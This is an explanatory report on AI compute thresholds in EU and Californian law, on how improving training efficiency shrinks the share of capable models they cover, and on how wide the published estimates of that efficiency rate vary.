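# How fast fixed compute thresholds lose coverage as AI training becomes more efficient

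## What does a compute threshold cover, and how can it lose coverage?

A compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by how much computation went into training them. Developers of models above the line take on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting to a regulator, that mostly don't apply to developers of models below it. The United States adopted the first such line in October 2023 and the European Union followed in 2024, each with a fixed number. As training methods improve, a training run below the line can produce an ability that once required a run above it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A fixed threshold might stay useful for years if the rate is near the low end of that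 range, but could be badly out of date within months if it is near the high end.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A similar unit, FLOP/s, measures how many operations a chip can perform each second. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that analogy FLOP/s is the car's speed.

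Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. In real training runs, chips run well below full speed, partly because they wait for data. At half speed, 10,000 of these chips would take nearly eleven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can also estimate the total without looking at the hardware. A language model consists of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which costs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs roughly four more. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

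C ≈ 6 × P × D

In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) gives the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 130 times as much compute, for instance by training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens.

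Training compute therefore depends on more than a model's size. Another model on the Commission's list has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the model six times larger used. The Commission accepts compute estimates within 30% of the true value, a small error given that the two main legal thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

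### What the line is for

Ideally, regulators would select models by the harm they could do. Nobody can measure that before a model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow and unreliable, since it is particularly hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Training compute is much easier to estimate and check. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how many operations a run will take before it starts, and the companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design.

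Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through a series of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures the size of its errors when it predicts data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is loose, and they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore recommend using a threshold as an "initial filter". Under their proposal, crossing the threshold would bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to test it, and the test results would then determine which safeguards the model needs.

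The rest of this report uses two thresholds as examples. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The US example is 10^26 FLOP. This threshold first appeared in a presidential order that has since been revoked, and it now defines a "frontier model" in a California statute, which the law firm Orrick (2025) summarises in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

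Whether compute counts towards these totals depends on when it is used. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns general knowledge from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills through methods such as further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The European and Californian rules both add the compute from these stages together. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, because the later stages usually took only about 1% as much compute. They acknowledged, however, that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Inference compute is what a finished model uses when it runs, and it can be considerable when the model reasons at length before answering. Neither total includes the inference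 compute that users consume after release.

Coverage is the share of models with a given level of capability or risk that are above the compute threshold. If ten models can do something dangerous and seven of them are above the threshold, coverage is 70%. The total number of models above the threshold can grow while coverage shrinks.

The European Commission can still designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities or impact. But someone first has to notice the model and make the case. A model above the threshold is automatically presumed to pose systemic risk, and the provider has to argue that it doesn't.

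### Two drifts in opposite directions

As developers' budgets grow, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year from 2010 to the early 2020s. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from roughly 30 when it was written. Cheaper chips also bring more models over the threshold because the same money buys more operations, though they don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. If the threshold stays fixed, a rule meant for a handful of leading developers will come to cover dozens of ordinary ones.

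Ho (2026), in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, defines efficiency progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Researchers often call this "algorithmic progress", which Ho considers a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from the data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites figures showing that developers in 2019 needed 97.7% less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than was originally used to train it.

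Pilz and colleagues write performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f represents the methods of the day. As methods improve, the same b gives a higher p. The budget needed to reach a given performance therefore falls, so more developers can reach it, which the paper calls the "access effect". Performance at a given budget also rises for everyone, including those with the most compute, which is the "performance effect". The access effect is what undermines a fixed threshold.

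Let R be the least training compute with which anyone can currently reach a given capability. While R is above the threshold, the threshold covers every model with that capability. Once R falls below the threshold, a model trained with an amount of compute between R and the threshold can have the capability without being covered. How far coverage then falls depends on how many developers train models in that range.

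A hypothetical example combines both drifts. Four developers each train one model, and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. At the start, a dangerous capability, X, requires at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Over two years, better methods cut that requirement to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while every developer's budget quadruples.

| Developer | Compute at the start | Has X? | Above the line? | Compute two years later | Has X? | Above the line? |
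|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^25 | yes | yes | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
| B | 5 × 10^24 | no | no | 2 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| C | 2 × 10^24 | no | no | 8 × 10^24 | yes | no |
| D | 1 × 10^24 | no | no | 4 × 10^24 | yes | no |

At the start, the threshold catches one model, the only one with X, so coverage is 100%. Two years later it catches two of the four models that have X. A regulator who only counted the models on the register would see the number double and miss that coverage had fallen to 50%.

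If budgets had instead grown while methods stayed the same, only A would have X after two years. The threshold would cover both A and B, even though B's model lacks X. Coverage would still be complete, with some unnecessary paperwork. If methods had improved while budgets stayed flat, A and B would both have X, and the threshold would miss B. Budget growth therefore has a mixed effect once methods are improving. In the table, it moves B above the threshold, but it also gives C and D enough compute to reach X.

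Whether regulators should respond by lowering the threshold depends on which models they want it to cover. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, as Recital 111 explains, and Heim and Koessler read this as a target that moves as those models advance. On that reading, a fixed threshold soon becomes too low, which argues for raising it. If regulators want to cover every model that could, for example, help a novice make a weapon, the same threshold eventually becomes too high. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to account for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", which can call for changes in opposite directions.

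Lowering the threshold as fast as efficiency improves would keep it tied to a given capability, but it would also bring in start-ups and university groups that have little money for compliance. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a risk-based threshold needs to fall, because society may meanwhile get better at defending itself against models of a given capability. That seems right, but better defenses would reduce the harm an uncovered model could do without bringing it back above the threshold. From here on, this report focuses on the loss of coverage caused by efficiency progress.

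### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Studies of efficiency progress get different results partly because they measure different things. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, distinguishes two rates. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise what the largest training runs can achieve.

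Catch-up is easier to observe than frontier progress. Researchers can use release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute to find the model that reached a given score with the least training compute at each date. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a model with old methods and as much compute as today's largest models use. Hardly anyone has reason to pay for that, so researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

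There are good reasons to expect the two rates to differ. A developer catching up to a leader knows that the capability is attainable and often knows something about how the leader reached it. The follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and this can save a great deal of compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, for about 3% of the compute. The first developer to reach a capability has no stronger model to train on. On the other hand, extra compute may bring sharply diminishing returns at the leading edge, and better methods would then account for more of the progress there. Scher is unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

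The Commission's guidelines allow a developer distilling a model to leave the teacher's training compute out of the student's total. The student can therefore gain abilities that took far more than 10^25 FLOP to create, while its own total stays small.

Coverage depends more on how quickly other developers catch up than on how quickly the frontier advances. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers who spend most on compute. Those training runs are the most likely to exceed a threshold, so the threshold probably covers a new danger when it first arises. Coverage is lost later, when others reproduce the capability with less compute, and this could continue even if the largest models stopped improving. Rapid frontier progress brings new capabilities sooner, but in runs that a regulator is already likely to see.

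A measured catch-up rate depends on which model it starts from. If the first model to reach a score used compute wastefully, the next few will easily reach the same score with less, and the rate will look fast. One of Scher's readers raised this objection about models such as xAI's Grok 3. Such a drop in required compute still matters if it takes the requirement below the threshold, but it is a poor guide to how fast the requirement will keep falling.

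As the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, regulators can lower the threshold to maintain coverage, but only for a while. *The Closing Window* describes how this stops working once the compute needed is small enough for clusters of chips that no authority monitors or, in the extreme case, for a single consumer graphics card.

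## How long does a threshold last at a given rate of progress?

How long a fixed threshold keeps covering a capability depends on how far above the threshold the capability first appeared and on how quickly better methods reduce the compute it needs. Let C0 be the training compute of the first model with the capability. Let r be the annual efficiency factor, meaning how many times less compute the same capability needs after one year. If r is 3, the requirement falls to a third of C0 after one year and to a ninth after two. After t years it is

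C(t) = C0 × r^(−t)

The requirement has fallen k-fold once r^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln r = ln k, and so

t = ln k / ln r

To find when the requirement reaches a threshold of L FLOP, set k to C0 / L.

Researchers report the rate in several units. A halving time of h months corresponds to r = 2^(12/h), because a year contains 12/h halvings. A halving time of eight months therefore gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8× a year. Others report orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of r. Epoch AI describes the growth of training compute for leading language models in all three ways, as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

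Estimates in different units can be closer than they look. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates of a halving every 8 months, about 4× a year and around 3× a year. The last two correspond to halving times of about 6 and 7½ months.

The table below converts six values of r, which span most of the central estimates from studies of existing models.

| r (per year) | Halving time | Tenfold time | Hundredfold time |
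|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 0.77 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.56 years | 1.1 years |

The tenfold time is also how long the compute needed for a capability takes to fall from the Californian threshold to the EU one. During that period, a developer can reach the capability without crossing the Californian threshold but must still cross the EU one.

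The times shrink slowly as r grows. Doubling r from 10 to 20 shortens the time needed for a tenfold efficiency gain by only 23%. Halving that time would require raising r from 10 to 100.

### A worked example

Suppose that the first model to reach some dangerous capability is trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI gives about that figure for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. If the compute needed to reach the capability falls threefold each year (r = 3), it takes ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.5 years, to fall fivefold to 10^26 FLOP. A fiftyfold fall to 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.6 years. At r = 10, the same reductions take about 0.7 and 1.7 years.

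A threshold covers a capability for much less time if the capability first appears just above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. By the formula, other developers could match GPT-4 using less compute than the threshold after eight months at r = 3, or four months at r = 10.

Regulators can gain time by setting the threshold well below the compute at which they expect trouble. Heim and Koessler suggest adding a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" to allow for future improvements in post-training. If all efficiency progress, not just post-training improvements, uses up the buffer, it lasts one tenfold time, which is 2.1 years at r = 3 but less than seven months at r = 60.

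Policymakers could also keep moving the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe two ways to do this. Officials can revise a fixed number, or the law can set a rule that changes the number automatically. One of their example rules keeps the threshold an order of magnitude below the largest training run, so the threshold would rise as the largest runs grew. A rule meant to track a given capability would instead divide the threshold by r every year.

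Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold that officials can revise needs an update. If officials corrected the threshold only once a year, it would be too high by a factor of r just before each correction. If they corrected it every two months, that factor would reach only 1.2 at r = 3 and 1.5 at r = 10.

### From an uncertain rate to an uncertain date

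Nobody knows r precisely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The tenfold time is one year at 10×, about 7 months at 50×, and about 3.3 years at 2×. Across that range, the requirement in the worked example would fall below 10^25 FLOP after 1.0 to 5.6 years.

The tenfold time could be five months shorter than the best guess or more than two years longer. The range is lopsided because the time is proportional to 1 / ln r, which changes quickly when r is small and hardly at all when r is large. Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives an 80% range of 2× to 200×. Its upper end is four times Ho's, but this only cuts the shortest tenfold time from 7 months to 5. Lowering r from 2 to 1.5, by contrast, would lengthen the tenfold time from 3.3 to 5.7 years. A regulator estimating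 how long a threshold will last would therefore gain more from knowing whether r is 2 or 3 than from knowing whether it is 50 or 200.

Halving times are simpler to convert, because a tenfold fall always takes 3.32 halvings. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a halving time of 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 2.2 years, with an interval from less than 7 months to about 6 years.

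The tenfold time depends heavily on how the rates are averaged. Scher measured a separate rate for each of twelve capability levels, one of which was almost 30,000× a year. The simple average of the twelve annual factors is about 2,500×, which implies a tenfold time of three and a half months. Averaging their logarithms instead gives about 30× a year and a tenfold time of eight months. Averaging the logarithms is better here because progress multiplies from year to year and a single extreme value can't dominate the result.

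The starting value C0 is uncertain too. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is based largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". For some other models, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

A 2.2-fold error in C0 moves the predicted date by ln 2.2 / ln r, which is nearly nine months at r = 3 and four months at r = 10. This shift is the same however far the compute requirement has to fall, whereas an error in r shifts the date more the longer the fall takes. If the requirement starts at fifty times the threshold, an error in r usually matters more. If it starts at only twice the threshold, as in the GPT-4 example, a 2.2-fold error in C0 could eliminate the whole period of coverage.

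### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula gives the right dates only if four conditions hold:

- The rate of progress stays constant.
- The rate is the same at every scale of compute and every level of capability.
- The first model to reach the capability used compute efficiently.
- Other developers actually train models at the lower budget.

Progress often comes in jumps, but the formula assumes a constant rate. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. At a halving time of eight months, two years of progress reduces the compute needed eightfold. One invention of that size would immediately cut the compute needed for the capability in the worked example from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to below 10^26. The formula is therefore more reliable over several years than over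 several months, because jumps average out over longer periods.

The average rate can also change. If r were 3 for one year and 10 after that, the requirement in the worked example would fall below 10^25 FLOP after 2.2 years. A regulator who assumed r would stay at 3 would have expected this to take 3.6 years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models capability as a straight line that rises with the logarithm of training compute. In this model, better methods raise the line without changing its slope, so they save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. The paper acknowledges that the compute needed to reach a given capability might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but its dataset was too small to test this. Other researchers have since found signs that some gains depend on scale. If so, a value of r measured on small runs can't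 simply be applied to a legal threshold.

The rate of progress may also differ between levels of capability. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how quickly the compute needed to classify images at a given accuracy has fallen. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88%. At those rates, it would fall tenfold in 2.1 years and about two months, respectively. The paper presents this spread as a reason to distrust estimates based on a single performance level, and it would be rash to treat the 88% figure as a real rate of progress.

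**An efficient first model.** Suppose that the first developer in the worked example used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but that a more careful developer could have reached the same capability with 10^26 using the methods of the day. Suppose also that r is really 3, so that the true tenfold time is 2.1 years. An observer who compares later models with the wasteful first one will see a much faster decline:

| Time since the first model | Least compute needed | Apparent r | Apparent tenfold time |
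|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 75 | 0.53 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 15 | 0.85 years |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.7 | 1.2 years |
| 4 years | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.5 | 1.5 years |

If the first model used w times more compute than necessary, measuring the decline over T years will overstate r by a factor of w^(1/T). The error shrinks as T grows, but it is still noticeable after four years.

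Wasted compute can make a forecast too early or too late. In this example, the requirement falls below 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years. An observer who extrapolates from the first six months would expect that to happen only 0.9 years after the first model. Someone who knew the true rate but started from 5 × 10^26 FLOP would expect it after 3.6 years. They would also believe that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covered the capability for the first year and a half, when an efficient developer could have trained a model with the capability using 10^26 FLOP from the start.

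The same problem occurs with real models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around five times less training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could conclude that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3. The two models fall into the same band of test scores, but Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26. Scher agrees that nobody improved efficiency by an order of magnitude in that week.

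When Scher removed Grok 3, the decline for that score band slowed from 4.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. That lengthens the time for a tenfold decline only from 2.7 to 3.4 months, so Grok 3 explains part of the fast rate in that band but not most of it. Some of the apparent waste may also come from gaps in the data. Scher left out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good estimate of its compute, but it would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute.

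Coverage could last longer than the formula implies if followers don't train at the lower budget. C(t) is what a capable developer would need, whether or not anyone trains such a model. Developers may prefer to use the compute they save to train a better model instead of reproducing an old one. Pilz and colleagues add that the largest developers may keep their best methods to themselves, so the requirement can fall for them well before it falls for anyone else. They also note that a leading developer can publish a model's parameters, which lets others use its capabilities without paying for the training. That probably gives followers less reason to train their own version.

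At least some developers soon train models at the lower compute budget. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second was released about 7.5 months after the first and trained with roughly a tenth of the compute, yet it scored higher. Scher's calculation at 60× a year had predicted 7.1 months. A tenfold fall in 7.5 months corresponds to an r of about 40, though the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so inference compute makes up for some of the reduction in training compute.

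## How fast is training becoming more efficient, and how wide are the error bars?

The comparison between the two Qwen models gives one value of r, for one company over a few months. Most published estimates instead come from fitting an equation to dozens or hundreds of models. The main difficulty is that newer models usually have both more training compute and better methods, and nobody observes the effect of the methods directly. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain and that economists attribute to productivity. If researchers overestimate what compute contributes, they underestimate r, and vice versa.

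### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured a model's loss when it predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates loss L to the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

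L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no amount of training would remove. The second term is the error that comes from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better methods, Ho and colleagues let both errors shrink exponentially over time:

L = E + (A / P^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−d(Y − Y0))

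Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and d determine how fast each error shrinks. A later model can therefore reach the same loss with fewer parameters and tokens. The number of parameters needed falls at a rate of a/α a year and the number of tokens at d/β. Training compute is proportional to P × D, so the two rates add up:

ln r = a/α + d/β

The median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues round this to 8 months and 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a factor of about 2.7× per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

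Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions with different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time, typically explained 88% to 91%, so the researchers could hardly tell from the data which kind was right. If the exponents do change, the saving depends on the size of the training run and there is no single r. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI reports a wide range of rates across the dozens of versions and doubts that researchers can narrow it without much more and better data.

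Epoch AI has since widened the interval. Its 2026 list of estimates still gives the study's central estimate as 3× a year, but with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. Epoch AI's only explanation is that the new interval comes from updated data. It also mentions a bug in the original code, but the bug had little effect on the numbers. The new interval matches the halving times of 2 to 22 months quoted earlier from a revised version of the paper, although that version gives them as a 90% interval.

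Some policy documents still use the narrower interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2× to 6× a year, which matches the original 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes between 1.3 and 3.3 years, whereas the wider interval allows anything from seven months to almost six years.

### One scale for many benchmarks

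The 2024 study has two limitations that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. It covers only pre-training, and it measures how well models predict text, not what they can do. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, come closer to measuring capability, but each one is informative only for the short time between when models fail almost every question and when they answer almost every question correctly.

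In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(s × (C − Q))

In this paper, C stands for the model's capability, not for compute. Q is the benchmark's difficulty, s determines how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks share many models, the fit can be used to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

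Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units and continuously updated data, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. The single index number doesn't show such differences, and any r estimated from it is an average across skills.

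With F for training compute, the straight line that Ho and colleagues use to estimate efficiency progress is

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. They then estimate r in three steps.

1. They estimate k within families of models that share the same training methods and data but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.
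2. They use this k to calculate b for every model, leaving out distilled ones. Among models that set a new record for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They convert this rise, Δb, into compute. If C stays the same while b rises by 0.297, k log F has to fall by 0.297. Log F then falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, and F falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

In general, r = exp(Δb / k). The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

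| Family | k | Δb per year | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A low k raises r in two ways. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of each year's improvement, so Δb is larger. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute, because a developer without the better methods would need a greater increase in compute to match it. The rounded figures for LLaMA 3.1 give 28×, but the paper's own result is 20×. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. LLaMA 3.1 is also the newest of the three families, which arguably makes it the best guide to current models.

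For a legal threshold, the most relevant models are those that reach a given capability with the least compute, whether or not they set a record. Ho and colleagues came closer to measuring progress among these models in a version of their analysis that tracked the models with the highest b at each date. In that version, training efficiency improved about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

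They also fitted the same data in other ways. Estimating k from all models at once raised it to 0.22 and lowered r to 2.7×, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. This value of r is probably too low, because the fit attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. A regression of capability on both compute and release date gave 20×, with an interval of 7× to 40×. That estimate is also hard to trust, because compute and methods improved together and the regression has little basis for separating them. The tenfold time ranges from nine months to 2.3 years, depending on the fit.

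### When better methods and more compute go together

Parker Whitfill, an MIT researcher, showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this problem could seriously distort the 2024 estimate. Whitfill points out that the equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. But some developers are ahead of others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

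The resulting bias could go either way. Developers with the best methods may also have the largest datasets, since both require strong engineering. The regression then attributes some of the methods' effect to data, and the estimate of r is too low. But developers with better methods may instead use less data, because they can beat their rivals without paying for more. The regression then underestimates the effect of data, and the estimate of r is too high.

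Whitfill tested the size of the effect on artificial data with a true efficiency gain of 45% a year, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. The regression estimated a gain of only 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of a developer's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

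One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β, the exponent for data, is around 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is d/β, so a β that is nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole of ln r, the halving time would grow from 8.4 months to more than six years, and r would drop to about 1.1. The compute needed for a capability would then take about 21 years to fall tenfold, and a fixed threshold would lose little coverage to efficiency progress.

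That is probably far too slow. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason is that Ho and colleagues generally left out E, the loss that training can't remove. Without E, β describes how fast the total loss falls, not just the part that training can reduce, so it comes out smaller. d also comes out smaller, so the ratio d/β may change little. Ho and colleagues report that leaving out E made no practical difference to their halving times.

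Later models also make such slow progress hard to believe. In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Both used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At 1.1× a year, five years of progress would be equivalent to using only about 1.6 times as much compute. From these and other OpenAI models, Ho calculates a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

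Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate from existing models. The best remedy would be experiments in which researchers set the compute and the methods themselves. The Rosetta Stone method partly addresses the objection, because the models within a Llama family use the same methods. But its second step still compares models from different developers, who chose their compute for their own reasons.

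### An estimate from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon, which is measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

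Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon grows when training compute grows by 1%. Efficiency progress then follows from

ln r = (growth rate of the time horizon) / γ − (growth rate of training compute)

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. This value allows a rough calculation of r. Time horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold a year. With unchanged methods, that growth would require training compute to increase about 14-fold a year. Training compute actually grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.5 for better methods.

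The paper's own estimate is also about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Epoch AI lists it as 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×. The upper end is high because r is very sensitive to γ. In the rough calculation above, a γ of 0.6 would give 1.8× and a γ of 0.3 would give 13×. There are some signs that γ falls at the largest scales, which would make efficiency progress faster than the central estimate.

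The result closely matches the 2024 study's and, unlike that study's, includes some of the gains from post-training. But its interval is wide enough to include almost any other estimate. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the slopes from the same two families give much higher rates, 8× for Qwen 2.5 and 20× for LLaMA 3.1, so the choice of family can't explain why this estimate is lower. The difference must come from the measure of capability, the other models in the sample or how each study adjusts for compute.

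### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026, Ho reviewed all of these estimates for Epoch AI, along with Scher's direct measurements, which have a median of 16× a year. His best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. This is a judgement rather than the output of any one model, and he says it might change from day to day. It is higher than most of the statistical estimates partly because it is meant to include post-training. An 80% range is also narrower than a 95% interval for the same uncertainty. If Ho's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, his 95% range would run from no progress to more than 100× a year.

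Ho distrusts the published figures for several reasons. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Researchers who draw a line through models of similar capability usually have only a handful of points, and those who fit a more elaborate equation depend on the equation being right. He calls Whitfill's criticism of his own 2024 paper "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

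Ho is also suspicious of the estimates because they are so large. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2. At 10× a year, its methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho thinks better training data accounts for much of the gap. Another part may come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs, as experiments at MIT suggest, but he isn't sure the two explanations add up to a factor of a million.

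Ho still thinks "several times per year" is right, because different approaches all point to fast progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, independently guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. But the agreement between the statistical studies is weaker support than it seems, because the Rosetta Stone paper and Whitfill and colleagues both rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and both have to separate the effects of compute and methods, which improved at the same time.

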